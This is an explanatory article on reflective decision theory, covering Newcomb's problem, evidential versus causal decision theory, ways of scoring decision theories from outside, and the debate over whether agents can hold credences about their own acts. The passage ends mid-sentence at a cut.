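# Reflective Decision Theory: Judging a Choice from the Agent's Own Perspective

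## Two ways to look at the same decision

Reflective decision theory deals with agents who have beliefs about their own decision-making. Decision theory in general is about which act a rational agent should perform, given what it believes and wants. In most textbook cases, the agent is separate from the world it is deciding about. A walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs a view about the weather, but how the walker thinks has no bearing on whether it will rain. In other cases, somebody may have predicted the agent's choice and acted on the prediction, or a person who thinks just as the agent does may face the same choice in another room. What the agent knows about how it decides is then evidence about the world.

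Someone outside a decision problem can analyse it by comparing what different agents would get, which is the external view. The agent facing the problem can also analyse it, using what it knows about itself, which is the agent's view. The two analyses sometimes disagree, and most of the argument about why has focused on one example from the 1960s.

### Newcomb's problem

An agent faces a clear box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast this choice, and put the million in the opaque box if and only if it forecast one-boxing. The predictor is right with probability R, whichever way the agent chooses. The agent knows all of this and cares only about money. The physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle, and the philosopher Robert Nozick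 first published it in 1969 (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Decision Theory*).

| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more, so decision theorists say that two-boxing dominates. But with a reliable predictor, the agent will probably end up in the top left cell or the bottom right one, where the payoffs are $1,000,000 and $1,000. Nozick pointed out that two respectable principles, dominance and maximising expected utility, seem to conflict here.

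### Evidential and causal expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. The expected utility of an act is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the agent's credence that it will come about. The result therefore depends on which credences are used. Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes a student who notices that studying is wasted effort if she is going to pass her exam, and also if she is going to fail. She concludes that she should not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as equally likely whether or not she studies. She might be 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she does not. With Schwarz's values for the outcomes (passing without fun 1, failing without fun −8, passing with fun 5, failing with fun −2), studying would then have an expected utility of 0.1, and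 not studying would have one of −0.6.

So the weights have to vary with the act. Evidential decision theory (EDT) makes them vary in the way probability theory already provides for, with credences conditional on the act. Where A is an act and the S are the possible states of the world,

V(A) = sum over all S of Cr(S | A) × U(A and S)

Here U is the value of the outcome, and Cr(S | A) is the credence in S and A together divided by the credence in A. An agent who follows EDT chooses the act whose performance would be the best news. Take Newcomb's problem with R = 0.9, and let value be proportional to money:

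- One box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two boxes: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

One-boxing has a much higher expected value under EDT. The two options have equal value when R × 1,000,000 = (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, which gives R = 0.5005. A follower of EDT will therefore leave the $1,000 behind if the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, which is only slightly better than a coin toss.

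Critics of EDT object that it runs together two kinds of dependence. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is evidence that it will land heads next time, though the first toss does nothing to the second. Causal decision theory (CDT) has the agent choose the act that can be expected to bring about the best results, ignoring correlations the act does not cause. There are several formulations. Robert Stalnaker proposed in 1972 to weight each outcome by the credence that, if the agent were to perform A, then S would obtain. David Lewis's version of 1981 is easier to calculate with:

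U(A) = sum over all K of Cr(K) × U(A and K)

Each K is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its present acts. The agent's credence in K is unconditional, so it stays the same whichever act the agent imagines performing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the versions agree in cases that meet their background assumptions.

In Newcomb's problem, the K that matter are "the opaque box is full" and "the opaque box is empty", since the agent can no longer influence which is true. Let q be the agent's credence that the box is full. One-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever the value of q, and R no longer affects the comparison.

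The same reasoning can be shown in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly influences the second. In Newcomb's problem, some earlier state of the agent, such as the state of its brain the night before, influences both the forecast and the act, so arrows run from that state to each of them. The forecast and the act each have an arrow to the money. An intervention sets a variable by hand and cuts the arrows that normally determine it. To evaluate two-boxing causally, one sets the act to "two boxes", deletes the arrow from the brain state to the act, and leaves everything else alone. The forecast stays the same because no arrow leads to it from the act.

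Schwarz supports the causal verdict by imagining a friend who helped fill the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would be better for the agent. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full, so the agent knows her advice without seeing the signal. Defenders of one-boxing point to all the earlier players who took one box and left with a million. More than fifty years of argument have produced no consensus.

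### Leong's distinction

Schwarz's friend and an observer who tallies earlier players' winnings both view the problem from outside, but they give opposite advice. The friend compares two acts given what is already in the boxes, whereas the observer compares two kinds of agent, whose boxes have different contents. Taking an outside view therefore doesn't determine the advice unless we also specify what the outsider is comparing.

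In *Embedded vs. External Decision Problems* (2020), Chris Leong, who writes on the discussion site LessWrong, distinguished two views of a decision. On the external view, an observer uses a decision theory to score agents, who need not use it themselves. The theory combines a method for constructing the alternatives (evidential or causal, for instance) with a method for evaluating them (expected utility, or a cautious rule such as judging each act by its worst outcome). An observer who maximises utility can score creatures of habit or people who toss coins, and can care about total utility even if they do not.

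An agent inside the problem that knows which decision theory it follows still uses that theory to rank acts, but the fact that it follows the theory is also what Leong calls a "data-point about the world". From it, the agent may learn what it is likely to do tomorrow, how many agents like itself there are, or what a copy of it would choose. Leong calls the agent's view the embedded view. *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals* (2019), an earlier post by Leong, distinguishes the external question of which decision maximises utility from the internal question of which decision maximises utility for a utility maximiser, where the words "for a utility maximiser" can remove options.

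Newcomb's problem shows how the data-point affects the arithmetic. The causal calculation left q, the credence that the opaque box is full, unspecified. An agent that knows it follows CDT can fill it in. It expects to take both boxes, and with R = 0.9 it expects that the predictor foresaw this, so q is 0.1. Two-boxing is then worth $101,000 and one-boxing $100,000. For an agent certain that it would one-box, q would be 0.9, and the causal values would be $901,000 for two-boxing and $900,000 for one-boxing. This difference in self-knowledge changes both values by $800,000 but not their order, because both acts gain equally from a full box. In a problem where one act gains more than the other, a shift in q could reverse the ranking.

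Leong also uses the distinction to defend the Smoking Lesion problem against a charge of inconsistency. In this problem, a lesion causes cancer and also makes people more likely to smoke, while smoking itself does no harm. Abram Demski, a researcher on the foundations of agency, objected that the lesion cannot make people more likely to smoke if they all follow EDT, because they will all do whatever EDT ranks highest, and the lesion can only influence them if the two acts tie. Leong grants this about a population of EDT agents, but replies that an observer can consistently use EDT to score people who do not follow it. This defends the problem as an exercise in scoring, but does not address what an agent that does follow EDT should believe about its own lesion.

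### When only one option fits the description

The theory's double role creates a difficulty. Leong's example is an agent that follows updateless decision theory, roughly the theory that an agent should act on the policy it would have chosen before learning anything about its situation. Such an agent always one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, so no situation that fits the description contains this agent taking both boxes. To determine what it would have earned by taking both, someone has to change the description, and there is more than one way to do that.

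One way is to change only the act. The agent remains a one-boxer until the last moment, the predictor fills the box accordingly, and then the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000 if the predictor was right about its character. In the 2019 post, Leong calls these decision counterfactuals and objects that they describe an impossible person, who has one character until the moment of choice and then "magically" does the opposite. The other way is to replace the agent from the start with someone who takes both boxes and let the predictor respond to that person, who probably gets $1,000. Leong calls these raw counterfactuals and prefers them because each describes a world that could exist. A causal decision theorist can reply that a choice made now doesn't change the character the agent already had, so the impossible person is the right one to imagine. The payoff from taking both boxes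 differs by a million dollars between the two methods, and the description of the boxes and the predictor doesn't determine which method to use.

EDT uses Cr(S | A), which has the credence in A as its denominator. An agent certain that it will take one box assigns zero credence to taking two, so the value of two-boxing is undefined. The causal formula still yields a number, as the figures above show, but it does so by supposing that the agent does something it is sure it will not do.

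Some readers will object, as one commenter under Leong's post did, that the agent could still have taken both boxes. The reply was that the agent can do only what its code makes it do. Someone then countered that, in that sense, an agent whose code leads it to take both boxes could never have taken just one. This is correct, so the difficulty doesn't support either choice in Newcomb's problem. It arises for any agent that knows its own theory completely, provided the theory picks out a single act. If two acts tie, or if the agent is less than certain how it decides, more than one option remains open.

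*Reference Post*, a short note by Leong from February 2020, calls a problem trivial when the agent has only one possible act. One example is a variant of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the predictor never errs. An agent who sees the million can only take one box, because the predictor must have foreseen one-boxing. "What should the agent do?" then has a correct but useless answer, which is that the agent should do the only thing it can. Leong proposes keeping that answer for questions about what happens and introducing alternatives for questions about what to choose, without mixing the two. Another student mixes them by reasoning that the result of next week's exam has been determined since the beginning of time, and so goes to the beach. The student starts from a premise about the single course of events that will occur and draws a conclusion about how two courses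 compare.

The proposal clears up the fatalist's confusion, but it does not settle which alternatives to consider. An observer can decide which agents to compare, but the agent making the decision needs a way to suppose that it does something it knows it will not do. No one has settled how to build this for an agent that has read its own program.

### "Reflective" and "reflexive"

Writers use both words in several senses. In Leong's 2019 post, a problem is "reflective" when an agent considers its own decisions with full knowledge of its source code. This use raises the questions of which acts remain possible and what they would lead to.

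In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) calls a causal model of a choice "reflexive" if it includes a variable for the agent's state of deciding. This state consists of the agent's beliefs and desires and the intention they result in. An ordinary causal graph includes the act but not the state that produces it. Once that state is in the model, Spohn has to ask when the agent decides and what the decision causes besides the act. Spohn had been a two-boxer in Newcomb's problem since 1976, but with the enlarged model came to argue that causal decision theorists should take one box. Spohn's vocabulary is not strict, and an earlier article on game theory, *Dependency Equilibria* (2007), uses the phrase "reflective expansion" of the standard theory.

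The LessWrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* uses "reflexive" in a wider sense, for any theory that can use information about the agent's own future decisions in making those decisions. According to the post, no such theory has won general acceptance, and some philosophers deny there can be one because they think an agent should not assign probabilities to the acts it is choosing among. In this wider sense, the first question is whether the agent may assign those probabilities at all.

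The wiki shared by LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, a site for research on making AI systems safe, gives "reflective decision theory" another meaning: a theory whose followers do not regret their choices on later reflection. The entry connects this with machines that can rewrite their own code, since a machine that disapproved of its way of deciding could replace it. Here the judgement is about the theory itself, which is reflectively consistent if its users, by its own standard, have no reason to want to decide differently. The entry's proposed solution comes from *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010), which claims that followers of EDT and of CDT would both choose to imitate a timeless decision-maker on a large class of problems if they could.

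## Scoring decision theories from outside

Leong's observer can score any agent by any theory. To say that one theory is better than another, the observer also has to pick a population of agents, something to change about them, and a measure of how well they do. For instance, the claim that one-boxers get richer could mean that people who already take one box end up richer, or that two-boxers would end up richer if somebody converted them. One can be true without the other, just as people who take vitamins may be healthier than people who don't even if the vitamins do nothing.

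### A model with the theory as a variable

*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander, 2026) makes all of these choices explicit with a structural equation model. Each equation gives the value of one variable as a function of its direct causes and a random term, which stands for everything the model leaves out. A full set of values for the random terms fixes everything about a person in the model, so Sjölander defines an agent as one such set and a population as a probability distribution over such sets. Intervening on a variable means deleting its equation and putting the chosen value into the other equations.

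For Newcomb's problem, the main variables are:

- D, the decision theory the agent follows
- M, the agent's subjective model, meaning its beliefs about how the world works
- A, the act (0 for one box, 1 for both)
- Y, the prediction (0 for one box, 1 for both)
- U, the agent's utility, here the money it receives

Another variable, G, covers whatever else the predictor consults, such as age or education. D influences M, and the two together determine the act of anyone who follows EDT or CDT. As in the earlier causal graph, no arrow runs from A to Y, and none runs from Y to A because the agent doesn't know the prediction. Sjölander draws an arrow from D to Y, since a predictor might pick up signs of an agent's theory in its eye movements or neural activity.

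The score for a theory d is E(U(d)), the average utility in the population if an intervention made everyone follow d. Sjölander imagines a policy-maker who could promote one theory through education or regulation. The score differs from E(U | A = a), the average utility among people who perform act a, and from E(U(a)), the average if everyone were made to perform it. EDT maximises the first of these averages and CDT the second, so using either as the score would decide the winner in advance.

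Sjölander's theorems rest on two assumptions. The first is that agents have correct models, at least of the quantity their own theory tells them to maximise. Without this assumption, a theory could score badly just because its followers believed falsehoods. The second is that a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. This would fail if, say, following CDT made people so introspective that they became unhappy.

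The paper also introduces a third theory. EDT and CDT, as Sjölander defines them, maximise averages over a population, whereas a follower of "personal decision theory" (PDT) maximises the utility it would get itself. Three theorems compare the theories:

1. If models are correct, all followers of EDT perform the same act, and so do all followers of CDT, because everyone who follows a given theory is maximising the same average.
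2. Under both assumptions, CDT scores at least as high as any theory that has everyone act alike, which includes EDT. The theory matters only through the act, and CDT selects the single act with the best average result.
3. Under both assumptions, PDT scores at least as high as any theory at all, because it gives each agent the act that is best for that agent.

PDT can score higher than CDT. Suppose that 70% of people would be better off smoking and 30% would be better off not smoking, and that each person gets 1 from the better option and 0 from the worse one. If everyone follows CDT, everyone smokes and the average payoff is 0.7. If everyone follows PDT, the average is 1.

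The proofs take only a few lines, and the results depend mostly on the assumptions. For a follower of PDT, a correct model gives the exact result of each act for that particular agent, and hardly anyone has such a model. Sjölander's CDT is also narrower than the usual version. In Lewis's formula, the agent's credences are about its own situation and can draw on anything it knows about itself, so a follower of Lewis falls somewhere between Sjölander's CDT and PDT. Sjölander suspects that some earlier authors had the personal reading in mind without saying so.

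### The arrow from theory to prediction

In Newcomb's problem, the arrow from D to Y gives the theory a second route to the money, one that bypasses the act. The assumption of no direct effect then fails, and the guarantees for CDT and PDT lapse. The scores have to come from the payoffs. Let x be the $1,000 and z the $1,000,000, so that U = xA + z(1 − Y). Then

E(U(d)) = x × p(A(d) = 1) + z × (1 − p(Y(d) = 1))

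where A(d) and Y(d) are the act and the prediction that would result if D were set to d. Followers of CDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one as long as the predictor is slightly better than chance. This gives

E(U(CDT)) = x + z × (1 − p(Y(CDT) = 1))

E(U(EDT)) = z × (1 − p(Y(EDT) = 1))

Let Δ be p(Y(CDT) = 1) − p(Y(EDT) = 1), the amount by which switching everyone from EDT to CDT raises the chance of a two-box forecast. CDT's score minus EDT's is x − zΔ, so CDT beats EDT exactly when Δ is below x/z, which is 0.001 with these sums.

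| Δ | CDT's score minus EDT's |
|---|---|
| 0 | +$1,000 |
| 0.0005 | +$500 |
| 0.8 | −$799,000 |

Δ is 0.8 if the predictor is right 90% of the time about followers of either theory, even after someone changes which theory they follow. CDT then scores $101,000 and EDT scores $900,000, the same values that EDT assigns to the two acts.

A predictor can be just as accurate in the existing population when Δ is zero. Suppose the predictor goes only by age and education, forecasts two-boxing for half the population, and is right about 90% of people. Teaching everyone a new theory doesn't change their age or education, so the forecasts stay the same. People then average $501,000 if everyone learns CDT and $500,000 if everyone learns EDT. The predictor would now be right only half the time. Someone might object that this is no longer Newcomb's problem, but the usual story specifies only that the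 predictor is reliable, not what would happen to the forecasts if people changed their theories. Sjölander thinks the arrow fits the standard story, which gives no value for its strength.

These results assume that theories recommending the same act to everyone face the same forecasts. PDT also recommends taking both boxes, so it ties with CDT. Theories that randomise can sometimes do better than either. For example, the predictor might forecast two-boxing only for agents who are more likely than not to take both boxes. An agent who took both exactly half the time would then average $1,000,500 under Sjölander's formula.

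### "Why ain'cha rich?"

One-boxers were using an informal version of the score to taunt two-boxers long before anyone wrote it down as a formula. One-boxers have their millions and two-boxers have their thousands, so they asked, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Lewis replied for the two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that the riches "were reserved for the irrational" and that two-boxers never had any choice about the million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so taking only the opaque box would have left them with nothing.

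Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem* (2019), supports this reply with a parallel case. An observer fills the opaque box for people who appear to have blue eyes. One-boxers happen to have blue eyes and two-boxers don't, so one-boxers get rich. Nobody would credit their wealth to good judgement, since each one-boxer leaves $1,000 behind for no reason. Newcomb's predictor might similarly scan brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. Wells argues that this property would then explain the difference in wealth, as eye colour does in the first case.

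The parallel is close if learning a new decision theory would not alter the neural property, just as it would not change someone's eye colour. If it would alter the property, then Δ is above zero and the theory is part of the explanation. Wells can still answer that the scan is over by the time anyone chooses. That answer is enough to defend the act of taking both boxes, but it does not refute a one-boxer whose claim is about theories.

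Lewis called the dispute "a standoff" and did not expect the reply to persuade one-boxers, because by their standard no predictor can openly reward irrational choices. Suppose a predictor promises the million to those who will make whichever choice EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is one-boxing, then one-boxing becomes a sign of a million, so EDT recommends it and it is not irrational. The same happens if the choice is two-boxing. If EDT ranks the choices equally, the predictor never leaves a million, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more and the choices are not equal. A follower of EDT can therefore never expect, at the moment of choice, that the irrational option will pay more.

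Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a dialogue between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe recalls an earlier round with transparent boxes, in which she and Erica each found the left box empty. Fred found a million dollars in his, left behind the $1,000 in the other box, and won more than either of them. Erica thinks Fred chose badly. She says his winnings don't show otherwise, because he had different evidence and so faced a different choice. Chloe thinks Erica's winnings from taking one box don't show that she chose well either, because Erica had more money in front of her than Chloe did.

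They then try to agree on a fair long-run comparison. Erica compares the average earnings of one-boxers and two-boxers. Chloe compares two-boxers' average earnings with what one-boxing would have earned from the boxes they usually face, which is $1,000 less. By the end of the dialogue, Chloe takes wealth creation, rather than wealth, as the sign of a rational choice.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, answer the charge that Newcomb's problem rewards irrationality. They defend functional decision theory (FDT), which recommends taking one box. An agent following FDT chooses as though it were settling the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that no theory can do best in every problem, since a mind reader might pay a million only to followers of evidential decision theory. They therefore compare theories on "fair"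 problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behaviour in the problem at hand. They count Newcomb's problem as fair because the predictor pays anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons, and so penalises two-boxing rather than rationality.

This answers the complaint that the predictor is biased against a theory, but Lewis's observation that the two-boxer's box is already empty still stands. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no exact definition of fairness. They describe a game that punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The payoff depends only on the act, yet that agent always loses, while a follower of CDT might win. The game seems unfair to the FDT agent, but they have no general method for turning it into an equivalent game for a follower of another theory. Their suggestion that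 one theory might match or beat all its rivals on fair problems is therefore a conjecture, supported by the examples they have tried.

### Varying the act or the theory

In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) proposes that the two sides are imagining different experiments. He compares a decision theorist to a pharmacist who varies a treatment, controls for everything the treatment doesn't influence, and looks at the results. In decision theory, the experiment is a thought experiment, and its results follow from the description of the problem. An experimenter who varies the act holds the forecast fixed and finds that two-boxing earns $1,000 more. An experimenter who varies the theory has to start earlier, when the agent could still adopt one, and let the forecast respond. Followers of theories that recommend one box then tend to get the million. In Sjölander's notation, the first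 experimenter intervenes on A and the second on D.

Greene also describes a test that suits EDT, in which the experimenter just records how much people who perform each act receive on average. The three tests give different advice when both boxes are transparent:

| Experiment | Opaque box | Transparent boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Vary the act, with the forecast held fixed | Take both | Take both |
| Record average winnings for each act, given what the agent knows | Take one | Take both |
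| Vary the theory and let the forecast respond | Take one | Take one |

Greene holds that someone can recommend one box and still reason causally by asking what theories cause instead of what acts cause. *Why one-box?*, a discussion post on LessWrong, similarly distinguishes winning types of agent from winning decisions. A two-boxer can agree that one-boxers are the winning type and still credit a decision only with the winnings it causes.

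Nozick's original story describes the agent's confidence in the predictor, which doesn't determine who actually gets rich. For these experiments, Greene therefore stipulates that the agent's credences match the real chances, much as Sjölander assumes correct models. Greene also assumes unlimited powers of calculation and excludes rewards that depend on the theory itself rather than on the acts. Greene points out that, similarly, a flu drug hasn't failed if somebody poisons all and only the patients who take it.

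Testing theories does not favour one-boxing in every problem with a similar structure. In the Smoking Lesion, adopting a different theory does not affect the lesion, so a theory that forbids smoking deprives its followers of the pleasure without protecting any of them. Greene also considers predictions made before the agent was born. The agent's theory can't influence these, and Greene says an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced the agent. Sjölander's formula then gives Δ = 0, and theories that recommend taking both boxes score $1,000 more.

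Greene favors testing theories because it would be odd if being rational were a handicap when everyone has the same abilities, accurate beliefs and no special luck. Someone who tests acts can accept that rational agents sometimes end up poorer. Further experiments would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which experiment bears on rationality.

### Games in which EDT ends up poorer

EDT's followers don't always end up richer. Wells describes a box that holds either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill, depending on a fair coin toss. The agent can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it, which brings no extra benefit. A predictor has forecast which the agent will do and then set a light. The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was "free", off if the box holds the bill and the forecast was "pay", and otherwise set by another coin toss. The agent may look at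 the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

Suppose the predictor never errs. If the light is on, paying for the box proves that it holds the cheque, for a net gain of $3,000, while taking it for free leaves a one-in-three chance of the bill and an average gain of $2,667. If the light is off, taking the box for free proves that it holds the bill, for a loss of $4,000, while paying leaves a one-in-three chance of the cheque and an average loss of $3,667. A follower of EDT who looks at the light therefore pays for the box whatever it shows, and loses $2,000 on average. The agent foresees this, so it pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. In this case a coin toss decided what went in the box, so everyone had the same opportunities.

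Arif Ahmed objected in 2020 that the comparison is unfair because each agent knows which theory it will follow at the second stage, so the two begin with different evidence. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, replies that agents in Newcomb's problem also begin with different evidence, since a follower of CDT expects an empty box and a follower of EDT expects a full one. If this kind of difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes the original taunt unfair too.

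Weatherson adds a game meant to avoid the objection. A chooser sees the result of a coin toss and says "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has already predicted the chooser's strategy, hears the word and guesses how the coin landed. Every theory recommends Up after heads. EDT recommends Down after tails, because a correctly predicted Down is worth 44 and a correctly predicted Up averages 34. But under this strategy the chooser's word reveals how the coin landed, so the demon always guesses correctly and the chooser gets only 40 after heads. A causal theory of Gallow's recommends Up in both cases. The demon then has to guess at random, and a wrong guess after heads gives the chooser 400. Choosers who follow EDT average 42, while those who follow Gallow's theory average 127.

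If the payoff of 400 were less than 60, EDT would have the higher average. Yet the two theories disagree only about what to do after tails, when that payoff is no longer possible. Weatherson concludes that the average measures which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start, a question that followers of neither theory consider when they choose after tails. Weatherson aims this criticism at defenders of EDT who use the argument from riches, and leaves open whether defenders of theories like FDT may use that argument.

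### The agent in front of the boxes

An agent already facing the boxes is in a different position from the policy-maker. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* reports a reply by the causal decision theorist James Joyce. The agent believes the opaque box's contents are already fixed, so comparing a million with a thousand compares what two different people win, not the options open to the agent. Joyce can therefore advise people to become one-boxers before the prediction and still advise anyone who faces the boxes afterwards to take both.

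Barnett accepts this criticism of the argument from riches but still recommends taking one box. The agent knows that the prediction reliably matches its choice, and Barnett thinks this knowledge should count even though the choice does not cause the prediction. So judging the choice by the agent's own beliefs instead of an outside score doesn't settle the dispute either.

Telling the agent the value of Δ would not help either. If Δ is 0.8, a policy-maker acting before the prediction should teach EDT. An agent who learns the value after the prediction still has to decide whether to treat its choice as setting A, with the forecast fixed, or as revealing a value of D that the predictor has already detected. The policy-maker also needs no opinion about what a particular agent will choose, because the intervention on D determines the choice. The agent has no such intervention to rely on, and how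 much it should expect to find in the box depends on what it expects itself to do.

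## Whether an agent can have beliefs about the choice it is making

An agent that expects to take both boxes should expect to find the opaque one empty. This assumes that the agent has an act probability, a credence that it will perform an act it is still deciding about. Some philosophers think an agent cannot have such a credence, and others think a theory of rational choice should leave it out.

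### The principle

Spohn (1977), in *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model*, stated the principle that an adequate quantitative model of a decision must not contain credences for acts, even implicitly. The only exceptions are trivial, such as a credence of 1 in an act given that same act. Isaac Levi defended a similar view under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction".

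The principle covers acts that are fully under the agent's control in the model. Something might stop a person who sets out to walk across a room, but a model can leave out that possibility and represent the walk as a single act. If the model includes each step, the walk no longer counts as an act, because the agent can be unsure of finishing it.

People do seem to have credences about their own acts. Spohn's example is someone who says they are very unlikely to wear shorts outdoors next winter. Spohn takes this to mean the speaker doesn't expect a situation in which wearing shorts would be best, such as a winter day above 20°C or an offer of 1,000 Deutschmarks for wearing them. Once the speaker has to decide whether to put the shorts on, the remark is out of place. Ledwig's *The no probabilities for acts-principle* (2005) argues that the principle concerns acts the agent can perform now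 rather than acts it can perform only later. Spohn's more recent paper, *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, also limits it to acts "presently at issue". Agents may predict their later choices by predicting the situations they will face.

The principle rules out more than it first appears to. Suppose an agent's credence that the opaque box is full is 0.9 given one-boxing and 0.1 given two-boxing. If its overall credence in a full box is 0.3, its credence in one-boxing has to be

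(0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25

A model without act probabilities cannot contain an unconditional credence in anything that depends on the act in the model. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek (2016) considers this a serious drawback. Someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq may be sure that his wife will worry if and only if he picks Iraq. While he deliberates, he could not have any credence about whether she will worry. Someone with a twin who always makes the same choice could not have any credence about what the twin will do.

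### Bets on one's own acts

Decision theorists often measure a credence by the price a person would pay for a bet. Someone who will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains has a credence of 0.7 in rain. Spohn argues that this method fails for acts.

Suppose that A is worth 10 to an agent and B is worth 0. A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays 20 if she does B. Without the ticket, she would do A and get 10. If she buys the ticket for a price p and does B, she gets 20 − p, so she will pay up to 10. She will pay up to 30 for a ticket that pays 40 if she does B. Each price is the prize minus the 10 she gives up by not doing A, so the prices don't measure her confidence that she will do B. If they did, she would be both 50% and 75% confident of doing it.

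Smaller prizes don't help. If the ticket on B pays less than 10, she won't buy it at any price. A ticket on A is worth its full prize to her, since she can collect by doing what she already prefers. These prices therefore imply credences of 0 for B and 1 for A, whatever she thought before the bookmaker arrived.

Levi (2007) builds an argument on this result in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*. If credences are betting rates, the agent is certain that she will do A. Levi counts an option as available only if performing it is compatible with everything the agent fully believes, so B is no longer available. A principle of rational choice is supposed to narrow down the available options, and here there is nothing left to narrow down. Levi concludes that a deliberating agent should not assign these credences at all.

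Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, disputes both Spohn's arguments and Levi's. Rabinowicz points out that an agent with any doubt about doing A should be wary of paying nearly the full prize for a ticket that pays out only if she does A, because she could lose the price and has almost nothing to gain. She might be willing to buy the ticket and do A as a package, but not to buy the ticket on its own. Levi replies that the package is one of her options, so she has no room to doubt that she will carry it out. If she had no control over whether A happens, she could bet on it in the ordinary way, but then she would not be deliberating about it. Levi's reply works only for an agent who is sure, when she buys the ticket, that she will do A.

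Hájek denies that credences are betting rates. He is highly confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but a bet that paid him a million dollars for doing so would keep him awake. The bet changes the chance of the event, so its price is a poor measure of what he believed without it. Bets on one's own acts have the same defect. He adds that Spohn never mentions deliberation in his argument. If the argument worked, it would apply equally to an act next week that the agent isn't yet thinking about, because a bet made today could also give her a reason to perform it.

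Hájek also thinks Levi moves too quickly from certainty about being rational to certainty about the act. An agent might be sure that she will choose the best option and still need an hour to work out which one it is. Even someone who is certain she will order red wine is able to order white, because an act can be incompatible with what an agent knows about herself and still be physically possible. The same ambiguity about what an agent "can" do made Leong's one-boxer seem to have a single option.

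The betting argument shows that these prices don't measure act probabilities. Whether an agent could still have credences that this method fails to measure depends partly on what a credence is. In *Deliberation and Prediction* (2018), Liu and Price consider the dispute largely a matter of terminology, or of which model each side has in mind. In *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction*, they argue that Levi's slogan is correct if betting behaviour defines credence, as in a model based on Frank Ramsey's work, but that it is trivial to extend the model so that the slogan fails. Hájek holds that the main role of credences is to represent uncertainty, and people who are still deciding are uncertain what they will do.

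### Whether act probabilities do any work

Spohn's other argument is that act probabilities play no part in ranking acts. The agent needs to know what would result from each act and how much it would like those results. It then picks the act it likes most, however probable that act was. In the recent paper, Spohn says the main point was always parsimony, meaning that a model should not include quantities it never uses.

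EDT can also do without credences about the agent's own acts, although its usual formula seems to require them. Richard Jeffrey, who founded the theory, treated acts, states and outcomes alike as propositions with probabilities, and Cr(S | A) is normally defined by dividing by the credence in A. Spohn rejected Jeffrey's model for this reason in 1977. But the calculation uses only the conditional credences, so with R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 whether the agent's credence that it will one-box is 0.2 or 0.7. Hájek would treat conditional credences as basic instead of defining them as ratios, which would also give a value to acts the agent is certain it won't perform, for which the ratio is undefined. Spohn's ban on act probabilities does leave some combinations of acts without a value, because Jeffrey's theory values "A or B" by averaging the values of A and B, weighted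 by how likely each is.

In CDT, whether the probabilities an agent assigns to its own acts affect how those acts rank depends on the problem. In Newcomb's problem, these probabilities change the agent's credence that the opaque box is full, but not the ranking. They can change the ranking if one act gains more than the other from a favourable state and the agent's choice is evidence about that state.

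Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, defends act probabilities, which are an agent's beliefs about which act it will choose. Joyce holds that an agent should not act on its estimates of expected utility until they take account of all its available evidence about what its acts would cause, which can include evidence about what it is likely to do. In one of Joyce's cases, a brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss when they do. A would-be assassin who notices an inclination to pull the trigger therefore has some evidence that the shot would miss. On this account, act probabilities are predictions that can change as the agent deliberates, and they later come to reflect how strongly it is motivated towards each act.

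Spohn's parsimony argument therefore works for problems in which act probabilities make no difference to the ranking, including Newcomb's, but it can't show that they never make a difference. An agent might also have act probabilities that don't affect the choice. Hájek borrows a comparison from Edward Elliott. In Leonard Savage's standard theory, how much an agent wants rain has no bearing on the choice between acts that can't affect the rain, but nobody concludes from this that people have no preferences about the weather.

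### Acts without causes

Spohn's principle also determines how an act appears in a causal graph. The parents of a variable are the variables with arrows leading directly to it. To calculate the probability of a complete course of events v, one multiplies together the probability of each variable's value given the values of its parents:

p(v) = product over all variables X of p(x | values of X's parents)

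In Newcomb's problem, let C be the agent's earlier state, F the forecast, A the act and W the winnings. Then

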